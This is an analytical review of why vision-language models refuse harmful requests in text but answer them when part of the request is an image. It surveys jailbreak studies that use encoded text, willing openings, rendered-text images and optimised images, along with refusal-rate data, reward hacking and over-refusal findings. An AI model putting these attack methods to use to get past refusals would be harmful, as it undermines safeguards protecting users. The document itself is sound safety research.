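# Why safety training on text fails to carry over to images: competing objectives and mismatched generalisation in vision-language models

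## Vision-language models, safety training and the two explanations of text jailbreaks

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. People use these models to ask about photographs, screenshots, charts and scanned pages. Before release, developers usually give a model safety training, which comes after pretraining and teaches it to decline harmful requests. A jailbreak is an input that gets a safety-trained model to do what it was trained to decline.

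Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, traced the jailbreaks of text-only models to two failures of safety training. In the first, competing objectives, a jailbreak sets the model's training to continue text and follow instructions against its training to refuse. In the second, mismatched generalisation, the model's abilities extend to kinds of input that its safety training did not cover. Vision-language models are a harder case because they may refuse a harmful request in text but answer it when part of the request is an image. This difference in refusal is the multimodal safety gap. Judging whether the two explanations account for it requires knowing how an image enters a language model and how strong the evidence for the explanations was on text.

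### How an image becomes input

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into an embedding, a long list of numbers. Images must be converted to the same form. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, 2025) describes the common design, in which an image encoder breaks the picture into tokens and a connector maps these into the embedding space used for text. The image and text embeddings then form one matrix with a row for each token. The decoder, the main part of the model, processes all the rows together and writes the answer.

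The decoder therefore receives words and picture patches in the same form, as rows of numbers. But a typed sentence and a photograph of it produce different rows, even when the model can work out the same words from both. The design does not guarantee that a model trained to refuse the typed sentence will also refuse the photograph.

Vision-language models differ in when developers combine text and images. In late fusion, developers finish a language model on text, pretrain an image encoder separately, and then join them. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) describes a simple version, used in the open model LLaVA, in which image features pass through a thin projector into a frozen language model and the visual tokens form a prefix to the text. This keeps training simple but limits how closely text and images can interact, since the encoder cannot adapt to the language objective. Most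 vision-language models still use late fusion, according to *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (2026). After joining the two parts, developers commonly use visual instruction tuning, which trains the combined model on questions and answers about images and may itself contribute to the loss of refusals.

The alternative is to train one model on both media from the start. *More Than Seeing* (2026) describes the procedure, in which a single decoder receives embedded image patches interleaved with text tokens and learns to predict the next token, with the loss computed only on text tokens. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) lists Kimi K2.5, Llama 4 and Gemini as examples of this early-fusion approach and Qwen3-VL as a late-fusion model. These labels are not firm, since *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* cites a 2026 Kimi paper as late fusion.

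Comparisons of the two designs have mostly concerned ability. In *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (2025), early fusion beat late fusion across all the models trained, though the gap narrowed. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026) compared encoders for a language model already pretrained on text. A ready-made encoder did worse than one trained from scratch, mostly on charts, questions that depend on visual detail, and reading text in images. The weakness in reading text matters for jailbreaks because a request in rendered text (words shown as a picture) can only succeed if the model can read it. Neither paper's results show which design refuses more reliably.

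The order of training probably matters more for refusals. A developer using late fusion may finish safety training on text before the model has processed any images. With native training, the model already handles both text and images when safety training begins, so the developer can include images in the safety data but must still choose to do so.

### What safety training optimises

Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token in a very large body of text, some of it harmful. For the training that comes afterwards, Wei and colleagues point to the objective of InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI model on which, they write, GPT-4 builds. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, trained it in three steps. Contractors wrote demonstrations of good answers, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on them, which gave the supervised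 model. Contractors then ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, and the researchers trained a reward model to score the preferred answer higher. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusted the supervised model to maximise this quantity:

$$\text{objective}(\phi)=E_{(x,y)\sim D_{\pi_\phi^{RL}}}\left[r_\theta(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi^{RL}(y\mid x)}{\pi^{SFT}(y\mid x)}\right]+\gamma\,E_{x\sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\left[\log\pi_\phi^{RL}(x)\right]$$

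Here $\phi$ is the weights under training, and $\pi_\phi^{RL}$ is the model they define. The expression $\pi_\phi^{RL}(y\mid x)$ is the probability that this model assigns to answer $y$ after prompt $x$. The first average, $E$, is over the set $D_{\pi_\phi^{RL}}$ of prompts paired with the model's own answers. The term $r_\theta(x,y)$ is the score from the reward model with weights $\theta$.

The logarithm compares the new model with the supervised model, $\pi^{SFT}$. Its average over answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and the coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalises moving away from the supervised model. The last term, weighted by $\gamma$, rewards the model for still assigning high probability to text $x$ from the pretraining data, $D_{\text{pretrain}}$.

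If the supervised model would produce a particular refusal once in a thousand tries and training makes it nearly certain, the penalty is $\beta$ times the natural logarithm of 1,000, or about $6.9\beta$. Training favours refusing only if the reward for it exceeds the reward for the usual answers by more than that.

Wei and colleagues read this formula as a built-in trade-off between safety and pretraining, and their reading holds up, with some qualifications. They describe the penalty as a distance from the base model, but Ouyang and colleagues measured it from the supervised model, which had already learned to follow instructions. The penalty therefore favours following instructions as well as continuing text. Ouyang and colleagues also added the pretraining term because reinforcement learning had lowered the model's scores on public language benchmarks, a reason unrelated to refusals.

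In training InstructGPT's reward, Ouyang and colleagues put helpfulness first when a user asked for something potentially harmful. They gave priority to truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluation. InstructGPT is therefore a better example of the compromise than of a model trained hard to refuse. Later work collected refusal data more deliberately. At Anthropic, according to Peláez-González and colleagues, some workers chose the most helpful and honest answer, while others tried to provoke harmful answers and ranked them. The InstructGPT data were text, and over 96% of it was English.

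### Counting refusals and successes

The refusal rate is the share of requests in a test set that the model declines. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that the model answers harmfully, as scored by a stated judge. The two need not add up to 100%, because a model can also go off topic or misunderstand the request. Wei and colleagues labelled such cases separately. When they gave GPT-4 requests in a simple letter-substitution cipher, it refused 22% and answered 16% harmfully, and the other 62% were unclear. The refusal rate was low mostly because GPT-4 read the cipher poorly. In any test with images, a low refusal rate can likewise mean that the model misread the input.

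A high refusal rate can also mislead, because it may include over-refusal, where a model declines harmless requests. Claude v1.3, for example, declined even a harmless control question when it came inside certain role-play prompts.

Who judges the answers also matters. Wei and colleagues labelled every answer by hand, which is rarely practical in larger studies. Mu (2026) recounts in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* that early automated scoring counted an attack as successful whenever the answer did not open with a stock refusal phrase. Researchers then turned to toxicity classifiers and, more recently, to language models as judges, some of which follow a rubric. Mu compared six current judges with human labels on two sets of text jailbreaks. On one set of 400 answers, the best judge, JADES, agreed with the human labels 92.3% of the time and counted 5.8% of the failed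 attacks as successes. On the other set, which had 330 answers and no outright refusals, the JailbreakBench judge was 85.5% accurate, but human labels confirmed only 64.7% of the answers it marked as jailbreaks.

Errors of that kind inflate the attack success rate. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) estimates that widely used GPT-4-based judging overstates it by 27% on average. For requests that combine image and text, *OmniSafeBench-MM* (2025) separately scores an answer's harmfulness, its fit to the request and its level of detail, and counts a breach only when the answer is both harmful and compliant. For these reasons, attack success rates from different papers are hard to compare. A difference between two conditions in one study, scored by the same judge, is better evidence, provided the judge errs equally often in both.

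### The test of the two explanations

Wei and colleagues tested their explanations by using them to build jailbreaks and checking whether the jailbreaks worked. They ran 30 methods, including a control that simply repeated the request, on OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo and on Anthropic's Claude v1.3. The main set held 32 harmful requests. OpenAI had used 16 of them to evaluate GPT-4 in its technical report, and the other 16 were adapted from Anthropic's records of red-teaming, or deliberate attempts to provoke harmful answers, so the developers had already worked on requests like these. Without a jailbreak, GPT-4 answered 1 of the 32 harmfully and Claude v1.3 answered none. Wei and colleagues ran only the three best methods on a second set of 317 requests, which GPT-4 had generated and which both GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 had declined without a jailbreak. They did not look at this second set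 until they had collected the data.

Wei and colleagues use competing objectives to explain jailbreaks in which a prompt asks the model to open its answer with a set phrase that sounds willing. The instruction is harmless on its own, and training penalises a model for refusing harmless instructions, so the model complies. In pretraining text a refusal hardly ever follows such an opening, so the most probable continuation is an answer. If this explanation is right, the wording of the opening should matter. When Wei and colleagues replaced the willing opening with a neutral greeting, the rate of harmful answers on GPT-4 fell from 0.22 to 0.06.

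Those rates amount to about 7 requests against 2, and with 32 requests a gap of five is too small to rule out chance. Neither version worked on Claude v1.3. A companion test gives stronger evidence that the content of the competing instruction causes the jailbreak. Instructions that ruled out the usual wording of a refusal got harmful answers to 8 of the 32 requests from GPT-4 and 5 from Claude v1.3. When the same instructions were inverted, both counts dropped to zero. This suggests that the jailbreak depends more on instruction following than on the habit of continuing text.

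The main evidence for mismatched generalisation comes from requests written in a standard text encoding. Large models learn the encoding in pretraining, but safety data are unlikely to include harmful requests in such an unnatural form. When both the request and the answer were encoded, GPT-4 gave harmful answers to about 11 of the 32 requests, Claude v1.3 to 12 and GPT-3.5 Turbo to one. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 91% of outcomes were unclear, and it also failed on a harmless encoded question, which suggests that it could not read the encoding. Lighter safety training is unlikely to explain GPT-4's worse result, since OpenAI had reported that GPT-4 responded to requests for disallowed content 82% less often than GPT-3.5. The encoded requests got past GPT-4's refusals because it had an ability that the weaker model lacked.

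The encoding test measures more than the effect of unfamiliar input. When Wei and colleagues encoded the request but let the model answer in plain text, harmful answers fell to 3 of 32 on GPT-4 and none on Claude v1.3. Sending the encoded request with no accompanying instruction produced 5 on GPT-4 and 1 on Claude v1.3. Mismatched generalisation, as they define it, concerns unfamiliar input, which had a modest effect on its own. Most of the success also depended on the form of the answer. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that what the model has already written of its answer influences whether it refuses, and that the willing opening exploits the same property.

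| Test on the 32 curated requests | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request in plain form | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Willing opening | 0.22 | 0.00 | – |
| Neutral opening | 0.06 | 0.00 | – |
| Usual refusal wording ruled out | 0.25 | 0.16 | – |
| Same instructions inverted | 0.00 | 0.00 | – |
| Request and answer encoded | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.03 |
| Only the request encoded | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

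*Share of requests answered harmfully, from Wei and colleagues; a dash marks a result outside their abridged table for GPT-3.5 Turbo.*

The highest success rates came from combining several simple methods. The best combination for each model reached 94% on GPT-4 and 84% on Claude v1.3. On the 317 held-out requests, the rates were 93% and 89%. For every curated request, at least one method worked on each model. Because the combinations exploited both competing objectives and mismatched generalisation, these results reveal little about why the models failed.

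### Scale and safety-capability parity

Wei and colleagues argued from these results that larger models and more data alone would not solve the problem. Competing objectives come from what training optimises, so a bigger model trained on the same objective has the same trade-off. They suggested that a full remedy might require giving up pretraining followed by fine-tuning, for instance by bringing human values into pretraining. They feared that scale could make mismatched generalisation worse, since each new ability adds a kind of input that safety training has to cover.

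The paper's own data are more mixed. The most effective role-play prompt succeeded on 97% of the curated requests with GPT-3.5 Turbo, 75% with GPT-4 and none with Claude v1.3, which had probably been trained against harmful role-play. Some weaknesses shrank from the smaller model to the larger, while new ones appeared. This fits the claim that scale alone is not enough to prevent jailbreaks, but it does not support a general rule that larger models are easier to jailbreak.

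Wei and colleagues also called for "safety-capability parity", meaning that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model they protect. A filter that cannot decode an encoded request cannot flag it, and human reviewers may have the same difficulty without assistance. The same argument applies to a text filter placed in front of a model that reads pictures. Parity is a plausible requirement, but Wei and colleagues argued for it from their attack results and did not test a defence built to meet it.

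They acknowledged that their experiments gave only "indirect confirmation" of the two explanations, because OpenAI and Anthropic kept the models' weights and training data closed. Nobody outside the companies could check whether the safety data lacked encoded requests, or change the training objective and see whether the jailbreaks stopped working. Researchers can do both with open models. They can also study the models' internal activations, for example to look for a refusal direction, along which refused and answered requests differ.

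### What text-only research has added since 2023

GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3 have long been superseded, and the jailbreak success rates measured on them are now only of historical interest. Researchers still use the two explanations, however. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) sorts text jailbreaks by them. *SafeWork-R1* (2025), which describes a model trained for safety alongside reasoning, reports the rate of harmless responses separately for the jailbreaks each one covers.

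The most direct new evidence comes from changing a model's safety training. *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that safety tuning the open model Qwen3 on some categories of unfinished harmful text made it more vulnerable to most of the categories left out. Mismatched generalisation predicts this failure to carry over, and here the training set is known. The paper also suggests a conflict of objectives, since an abrupt refusal in mid-text goes against the pretrained tendency to continue coherently. It offers both explanations as hypotheses about one kind of prompt.

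*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (Shida, Imai and Kansa, 2026) claims support for mismatched generalisation from attacks on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b. The attack success rate rose from 14.3% (one of seven harm categories) with a single technique to 71.4% (five of seven) with a combination. This is weak evidence for either explanation, because there are only seven categories and combining techniques adds both unfamiliar input and competing instructions, so the design cannot separate their effects.

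The broadest recent data on scale come from *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), which tested eight open-weight models on 264 harmful requests, first worded plainly and then altered with known text jailbreaks. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. It rose by about 21 percentage points on average for the three models with 31 billion parameters or fewer, while three of the five larger models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack. Maple and colleagues call the pattern tentative. A large model may have been robust, may have misread the altered request, or may have refused because the prompt looked like a jailbreak, and automated judges tended to mark safe answers as unsafe. The larger models may also have had better safety training, so the result does not contradict the claim about the effect of scale alone, but it weakens the simpler claim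 that vulnerability grows with size.

Peláez-González and colleagues define the two explanations in terms of three bodies of text: all the pretraining data, the helpful examples in the safety data and the harmful ones. Competing objectives arise where the helpful and harmful examples overlap. Mismatched generalisation occurs in the parts of the pretraining data that the safety data don't cover. They add a third cause, lack of robustness, for regions that the safety data cover so thinly that a small change to the input can make the model answer.

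This makes the scheme tidier but changes its categories. Wei and colleagues describe a conflict between safety and the combined objectives of pretraining and instruction following, whereas the newer version describes one between helpfulness and harmlessness. When a user writes the start of a willing answer directly into the model's output, the newer version classes this as mismatched generalisation; Wei and colleagues classed a request for such an opening as competing objectives. Two careful schemes can thus attribute much the same behaviour to different causes, so a jailbreak's label is weak evidence about its mechanism.

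Peláez-González and colleagues expected images to make mismatched generalisation more likely. Developers can scrape new pretraining data from the web, but people have to produce safety data by hand, so a model's abilities with pictures can outgrow its safety training. As of April 2025, they knew of no research that had combined competing objectives with images.

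## What the two explanations predict when a request includes an image

Wei and colleagues developed their two explanations using text prompts, and applying them to images requires further argument. Wang, Long and colleagues (2024) asserted in *From LLMs to MLLMs*, a survey of jailbreaks, that both flaws in safety training exist in text-only and multimodal models. They ran no experiments, and they illustrated the flaws with text prompts.

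Wang and colleagues also sorted image attacks by cause. They put rendered text and images with optimised noise under mismatched generalisation. Under competing objectives they found little except text prompts that restrict how the model may respond, such as an instruction about something shown in a picture. That example fits mismatched generalisation equally well, because the harmful part of the request has moved from the text into the picture. Peláez-González and colleagues class optimised images as a failure of robustness rather than mismatched generalisation. We cannot tell which explanation is right by sorting attacks this way. We can test them only where they predict different results.

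### Three versions of mismatched generalisation

Wei and colleagues' account of mismatched generalisation seems to fit images. A vision-language model learns from large collections of images and text to read signs, name objects and follow written instructions. If its developers trained it to refuse using mostly text examples, its abilities with images may extend further than its refusals. Peláez-González and colleagues expect this too, but they give no figures for the amounts of safety and pretraining data.

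Even without any images in the safety data, refusals might still carry over. Wei and colleagues note that developers have claimed such transfer between languages. GPT-4 also refused most of their encoded requests when it could answer in plain text. Missing data are therefore not enough to explain a failure. Accounts of mismatched generalisation often run together three different claims:

- Missing safety examples: the safety data contain few or no harmful requests with images.
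- Unrecognised harm: the model reads the picture well enough to answer, but does not register that the request is harmful.
- Recognised harm without refusal: the model registers the harm, but this does not lead it to decline.

A lack of image examples in safety training could leave a model unable to recognise harm in pictures, or able to recognise it but unlikely to refuse. These problems may need different remedies. If a model cannot tell a dangerous object from a harmless one in a photograph, training it on more refusals may only teach it to refuse requests that include photographs.

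The choice of test images also affects which problem a study can detect. Wang and colleagues observed that most multimodal jailbreak datasets used openly harmful images, showing either toxic text or plainly dangerous objects. Such harm is comparatively easy to recognise, so a study using only these images will probably understate how often models miss harm in a picture.

### Competing objectives and the pull to answer

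The competing objectives explanation starts with visual instruction tuning, which rewards particular answers to questions about images. The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to one, so raising the probability of an answer's opening words leaves less for other openings, including refusals. If nearly every training example with an image ends in a helpful answer, the model may learn to answer whenever a request includes an image. When the request is harmful, this tendency competes with the training to refuse.

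Competing objectives account for the multimodal safety gap only if the model is more inclined to answer when a request includes an image. If tuning made the model more compliant on all requests, refusals would fall in text as well. This explanation also overlaps with the claim about missing safety examples, because the same training set rewards answers about pictures and omits refusals. Adding refusals to that set would change both the model's inclination to answer and the safety examples it learns from.

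Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Faceted Attack*, gave competing objectives a mathematical form, which they believe to be the first formal theory of jailbreaks of vision-language models. They start from the fact that reinforcement learning from human feedback often combines helpfulness and safety into a single score. Let $R(x,y)$ be the score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$. For some prompts, an answer that mixes harmful and safe content may score higher than a refusal:

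$$R(x,y_{\text{mixed}})>R(x,y_{\text{refuse}})$$

Training compares each score with $V(x)$, the score expected for that prompt. The difference is the advantage, $A=R(x,y)-V(x)$. The model's weights then change so as to increase

$$E\left[\min\left(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,A\right)\right]$$

where $\rho$ is the new model's probability of producing the answer divided by the old model's. The clip function holds this ratio between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$, which limits how much a single update can gain by changing the probability. Since $V(x)$ is the same for both answers, the mixed answer's advantage exceeds the refusal's by exactly the difference in their scores. Training therefore favours the mixed answer. Yang and colleagues call this reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the developers did not intend.

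The algebra is correct, but its conclusion depends on whether the reward model satisfies the inequality. Yang and colleagues tested this with three independent reward models and pairs of answers from six vision-language models. The mixed answer scored higher than the refusal in 57.5% to 97.5% of cases, depending on the combination. Every rate they report is a multiple of 2.5%, which suggests 40 pairs per comparison. If so, the lowest result is 23 out of 40, which chance could easily produce, and the highest is 39 out of 40.

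The comparison may also favour the mixed answers. Yang and colleagues obtained the refusals, such as a one-line apology, by asking the harmful question directly, but the reward models scored them as replies to a different prompt. A refusal written for that prompt might have scored higher. The study also used stand-ins for the reward models that trained commercial models such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the original reward models may rank the same answers differently.

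The theory of competing objectives has a more basic difficulty. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model only on the prompts used in training. If none of those prompts included an image, the model's response to a request with one depends on how it generalises from other prompts, so the theory also needs a claim about generalisation.

The inequality does not refer to images either, so a reward model could make the same mistake about a prompt written entirely in text. The argument gives some support to competing objectives as a cause of jailbreaks in general, but it does not explain why a model would refuse a request in text and answer it as a picture. It would explain this only if replacing the text with an image raised the score for complying relative to the score for refusing, which Yang and colleagues did not test in their reward comparison.

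### A worked example

Some invented numbers show why refusal rates alone cannot separate the explanations. Suppose a model's probability of refusing depends on a safety signal, $s$, and a pull towards compliance, $h$, through the logistic function:

$$P(\text{refuse})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s-h)}}$$

Suppose the probability of refusal is the logistic function of $s-h$, where $s$ is the strength of the safety signal and $h$ is the strength of the pull towards complying. When the two are equal, the model refuses half the time. If a harmful request in text gives $s=3$ and $h=1$, the model refuses with probability 0.88. If the same request is in an image, mismatched generalisation would lower $s$, say to 1.5, while competing objectives would raise $h$, say to 2.5. Either change alone reduces $s-h$ to 0.5 and the probability of refusal to 0.62.

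The two explanations predict different results when the pull is removed ($h=0$). The model with the stronger pull then refuses the image request with probability 0.95, the same as for the text request, so the gap between text and image closes completely. The model with the weaker signal refuses the image request with probability 0.82, so the gap closes only partly.

The same example can show whether the model failed to detect the harm or detected it but did not refuse. Let $s = rw$, where $r$ is how strongly the model detects the harm and $w$ is how much that detection counts towards refusing.

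| Illustrative case | $r$ | $w$ | $s$ | $h$ | Refusal probability | With $h=0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request in text | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Image, harm weakly recognised | 0.5 | 3 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| Image, harm recognised but weakly linked to refusal | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| Image, stronger pull to comply | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 0.62 | 0.95 |

*Invented values, for illustration only.*

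Measuring $r$ would identify the case where the model barely recognises the harm, and removing the pull towards answering would identify the case where compliance outweighs a normal safety signal. An experimenter needs both to tell all three image cases apart. In practice, nobody can set $h$ to zero. Researchers can change the task or the wording to make answering less attractive, but this may also change how clearly the harm comes across.

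The table is also relevant to whether a model that recognises harm but does not refuse has failed to generalise. Wei and colleagues describe mismatched generalisation as a model responding "without safety considerations", which seems to rule out a model that has registered the harm. But their formal definition requires only that safety training fail to extend to the input. Under that definition, a weak link between recognising harm and refusing counts as mismatched generalisation, because the model learned the link on text and it did not carry over fully to images. If the link is as strong as in text but a greater pull to comply outweighs it, the failure is one of competing objectives.

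Evidence that a model recognised harm usually doesn't settle which explanation applies. Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, asked five models harmful questions about images. The models had to either answer in words or mark something in the image with a point or box, a task called grounding. One model, VisionReasoner-7B, writes out its reasoning before it answers. On grounding requests that relied on social stereotypes, its reasoning supported refusal in 64.5% of cases, but it marked a target in over 99%.

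So the model often wrote down a reason to refuse and complied anyway. Shayegani and colleagues attribute the wider failure in grounding to mismatched generalisation, since safety training teaches the model to refuse in text and grounding training teaches it to produce coordinates. But the model would behave the same way if training had made producing coordinates a strong habit. Written reasoning is also an imperfect guide to what determined the answer.

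### Adversarial search as a rival explanation

Images may be risky for a reason largely unrelated to either explanation. Text is made of separate tokens, whereas pixel values can change in very small steps. This makes it easier for an algorithm to search for an input that produces a chosen output. Peláez-González and colleagues point out that computer vision researchers had developed such methods before language models accepted images. On this view, an attacker with enough access could optimise an image to produce harmful output, however thorough the safety training.

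Wang and colleagues class optimised images under mismatched generalisation, presumably because safety data do not contain them. But Wei and colleagues' definition also requires the input to fall within the scope of pretraining, and pixel patterns produced by a search probably do not. Wei and colleagues distinguished jailbreaks from the adversarial examples in older literature. They wrote that jailbreaks bring out abilities the model has, whereas adversarial examples mostly cause errors, and that people can usually understand the wording of a jailbreak prompt. An optimised image has the same aim as a jailbreak, but people may be unable to make sense of its pixels.

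Adversarial search cannot explain any failures on ordinary photographs or plain rendered text, because nobody has optimised the pixels. If optimised images work even against models with extensive safety training on images, missing safety data cannot fully explain those attacks.

### Predictions that evidence can test

The table below shows what each explanation predicts for refusals of harmful requests. A lack of safety examples has no separate column because it could cause both forms of mismatched generalisation shown. Its prediction concerns the row on safety data.

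| Test | Mismatched generalisation: harm not recognised | Mismatched generalisation: harm recognised, weak link to refusal | Competing objectives | Adversarial search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn the image into text | Refusals rise | Refusals rise | Refusals rise if the image creates the pull, but not if the wording does | Refusals rise for optimised images only |
| Add a blank image to a text request | No change | Refusals fall if any image weakens the link | Refusals fall if any image encourages an answer | No change |
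| Keep the image and question but change the task | Little change | Refusals fall if safety training did not cover the new task | Refusals fall if the new task has a stronger pull, and rise if it has a weaker one | No change |
| Add image safety data | Refusals rise if the data teach the model to recognise harm in pictures | Refusals rise, and more than with the same amount of text data | Refusals rise, but fall again when a request has a stronger pull | Refusals rise for ordinary images, while optimised ones still work |
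| Probe for recognition | Little sign of harm inside the model | Clear sign of harm | Clear sign of harm | No firm prediction |

Converting the image to text is easy but does little to distinguish the explanations, since most of them predict more refusals. A description may also state a danger that the picture only implied, making the harm easier to recognise. Wang and colleagues considered this conversion as a defence and judged it unsuitable for images with optimised noise, because a description cannot capture the noise. But leaving out the noise could also be useful, since noise that never reaches the answering model should lose its effect, unless it has already misled the model writing the description.

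A blank image tests whether the mere presence of an image changes a model's behaviour. None of the explanations in the table predicts that it will increase refusals, but it sometimes does. In *The Uncontrolled Variable*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) attached the same blank image to every request in a test set. On three of four commercially hosted models, refusals of harmless requests on sensitive topics rose by 23 to 51 percentage points. On a matched set of harmful requests, the blank image lowered the attack success rate by 5 to 18 points. The effect was absent on some open models and reversed on others.

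Zhang and colleagues describe this as a shift in the threshold for refusing. In the worked example, it would be an extra term added to $s-h$ whenever the request includes an image, whatever the image contains. Such a shift can hide part of a multimodal safety gap. If any picture makes a model more cautious, but harm is harder for it to recognise in a picture, the two effects partly cancel. Comparing text alone with text and a harmful image measures only the net effect, so a study should also include text with a blank image as a control.

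Changing the task while keeping the harmful content fixed is a good way to test whether models fail to recognise the harm. In Shayegani and colleagues' study, models given the same image and question refused less often when asked for coordinates in the image (grounding) than when asked to answer in words. The average refusal rate was 31 to 59 percentage points lower for grounding, depending on the type of harm. Failure to recognise the harm does not easily explain this difference, unless grounding also changes how the model processes the image. It remains possible that recognising the harm only weakly triggers refusal, or that a strong tendency to give coordinates overrides it.

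The result also stretches the definition of mismatched generalisation to cover unfamiliar outputs as well as unfamiliar inputs. Wei and colleagues provide some precedent, since their examples include requests for unusual output formats.

The most direct way to test whether missing safety examples cause the failure is to add safety data, varying the kind while keeping the amount constant. If the amount also changes, a rise in refusals may only reflect more safety training. Shayegani and colleagues came close to this design with the open model Qwen3-VL-8B. When they removed the grounding examples from the safety data, the trained model refused at most 3% of harmful grounding requests, fewer than before training. When they instead removed the examples with answers in words, refusals rose both for grounding requests and for requests answered in words.

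This favours an explanation based on what the safety data covered, although the training set without grounding examples had 20 refusals and the other had 100. Shayegani and colleagues reply that the 20 were enough to raise refusals in words on two of the three test sets. Quantity is therefore unlikely to be the full explanation, but 100 refusals of that kind might still have carried over. Both training sets included images, so the experiment tests transfer between tasks, not from text to images.

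To look for signs that a model recognises harm, a researcher can train a simple classifier, or probe, to predict from the model's activations whether a request is harmful. If the probe works on text but fails on images, the model may not be registering the harm in images, or it may be representing it in a different form. If the probe works on both, the activations contain information about the harm, but the model may not be using it.

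*When Safety Overrides Vision* (Gupta and Chakraborty, 2026) reports a similar gap between what models perceive and how they respond in cases of over-refusal. Under safety instructions, vision-language models often declined questions they could answer correctly under ordinary instructions. Suppressing refusal-related activations restored the answers, so the models still had the visual information they needed. A refusal, like an answer, is therefore poor evidence of what a model has recognised.

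Researchers have to intervene in a model's activations to learn whether it uses what a probe detects. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) reports such an experiment on ten models. In each model, 48 to 130 neurons identified using text accounted for much of the refusal behaviour, and disabling them lowered refusals by 9 to 33 percentage points on requests like those used to find them. Disabling them also consistently reduced refusals when images were present, while disabling neurons identified using images had no systematic effect.

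These models therefore already have a refusal mechanism that operates when a picture is present, which counts against the idea that images bypass refusal altogether. A harmful picture might still activate this mechanism too weakly, or the model's tendency to answer might outweigh it. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need to compare how strongly the same harmful request activates those neurons as text and as an image, and run a test that changes the tendency to answer.

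## Refusal rates when a request or its image is changed

The most direct way to measure the multimodal safety gap is to change part of a request and count how often a model refuses. Some researchers move the harmful content from the text into an image and compare refusals before and after. Others vary text and image independently, pairing a harmful typed request with a blank image, for example, or a harmful image with a harmless question. The results seem to conflict. Moving the harmful content into an image lowered refusals on all six models in the largest paired test, but several recent models refuse a harmful typed request almost every time, whatever image comes with it.

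### Moving the harm into the image

FigStep and MM-SafetyBench, both from 2023, are early examples of moving harmful content from the typed text into the image. FigStep is an attack that puts the harmful request in an image as rendered text and pairs it with a harmless typed instruction. MM-SafetyBench is a benchmark that removes the harmful words from the typed question and shows the subject in a generated picture, an image of the key words, or both.

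Weng, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested both methods in *MMJ-Bench*, using the same 200 harmful requests on six open models. With GPT-4 as the judge, the attack success rate averaged 51.7% for FigStep and 39.1% for MM-SafetyBench's combined images. With a classifier from HarmBench, the test set that supplied the requests, the averages were 25.1% and 22.2%, so the choice of judge affected the results more than the choice of method.

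Success rates also varied widely between models. By GPT-4's scoring, FigStep succeeded on 85.5% of requests with Qwen-VL but on 19.5% with the smaller version of MiniGPT-4. Weng and colleagues suggest that some of this spread may come from how well each model understands images. Models' ability to read encoded text requests made a similar difference. All six models are now obsolete. An attack success rate alone also cannot show what the image contributed, because the model might have answered the same request in plain text.

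A paired test solves that problem by giving the model each request in both forms. In *MMALIGNER*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested four open models and two commercial ones on 972 harmful requests from eight categories of MM-SafetyBench. Each request had a typed version and a version that combined an image with reworded text.

| Model | Typed request | Image and text | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
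| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 41.56 | 0.62 | −40.94 |
| LLaVA-NeXT (7B) | 30.35 | 4.01 | −26.34 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 82.00 | 49.79 | −32.21 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision (11B) | 76.23 | 49.28 | −26.95 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 83.02 | 57.00 | −26.02 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 69.03 | 46.91 | −22.12 |

*Refusal rates in per cent, and changes in percentage points, from Zhang and colleagues.*

The average refusal rate of the four open models fell from 57.5% to 25.9%. Zhang and colleagues report this drop as 31.61%, but it is 31.61 percentage points, or 55% of the original refusals. The drops for GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3-Flash are also in percentage points, and each model lost just under a third of its refusals. With 972 pairs, chance cannot explain differences this large.

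The direction of the effect is well supported for most of the models, but its exact size and the absolute rates are less certain, because Zhang and colleagues report conflicting figures later in the same paper. Those figures cover the undefended open models on 772 of these requests. LLaVA-1.5 refused 196 of them (25.39%), although it had refused only 6 of the full 972. Llama 3.2 Vision's rate is also higher in the later results, but Qwen2.5-VL's is lower (36.53%), so a uniformly stricter or more lenient judge would not explain the mismatch. If the later rates are right, the average drop is about 19 points, and LLaVA-NeXT's drop almost disappears.

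### Whether both versions ask for the same thing

Refusals could drop simply because the image version of a request is milder or vaguer. Zhang and colleagues tried to rule this out with two checks. In the first, they used GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3-Flash to classify whether the two versions of each request had the same intent. The models classified 97% and 98% of the harmful pairs as having the same intent.

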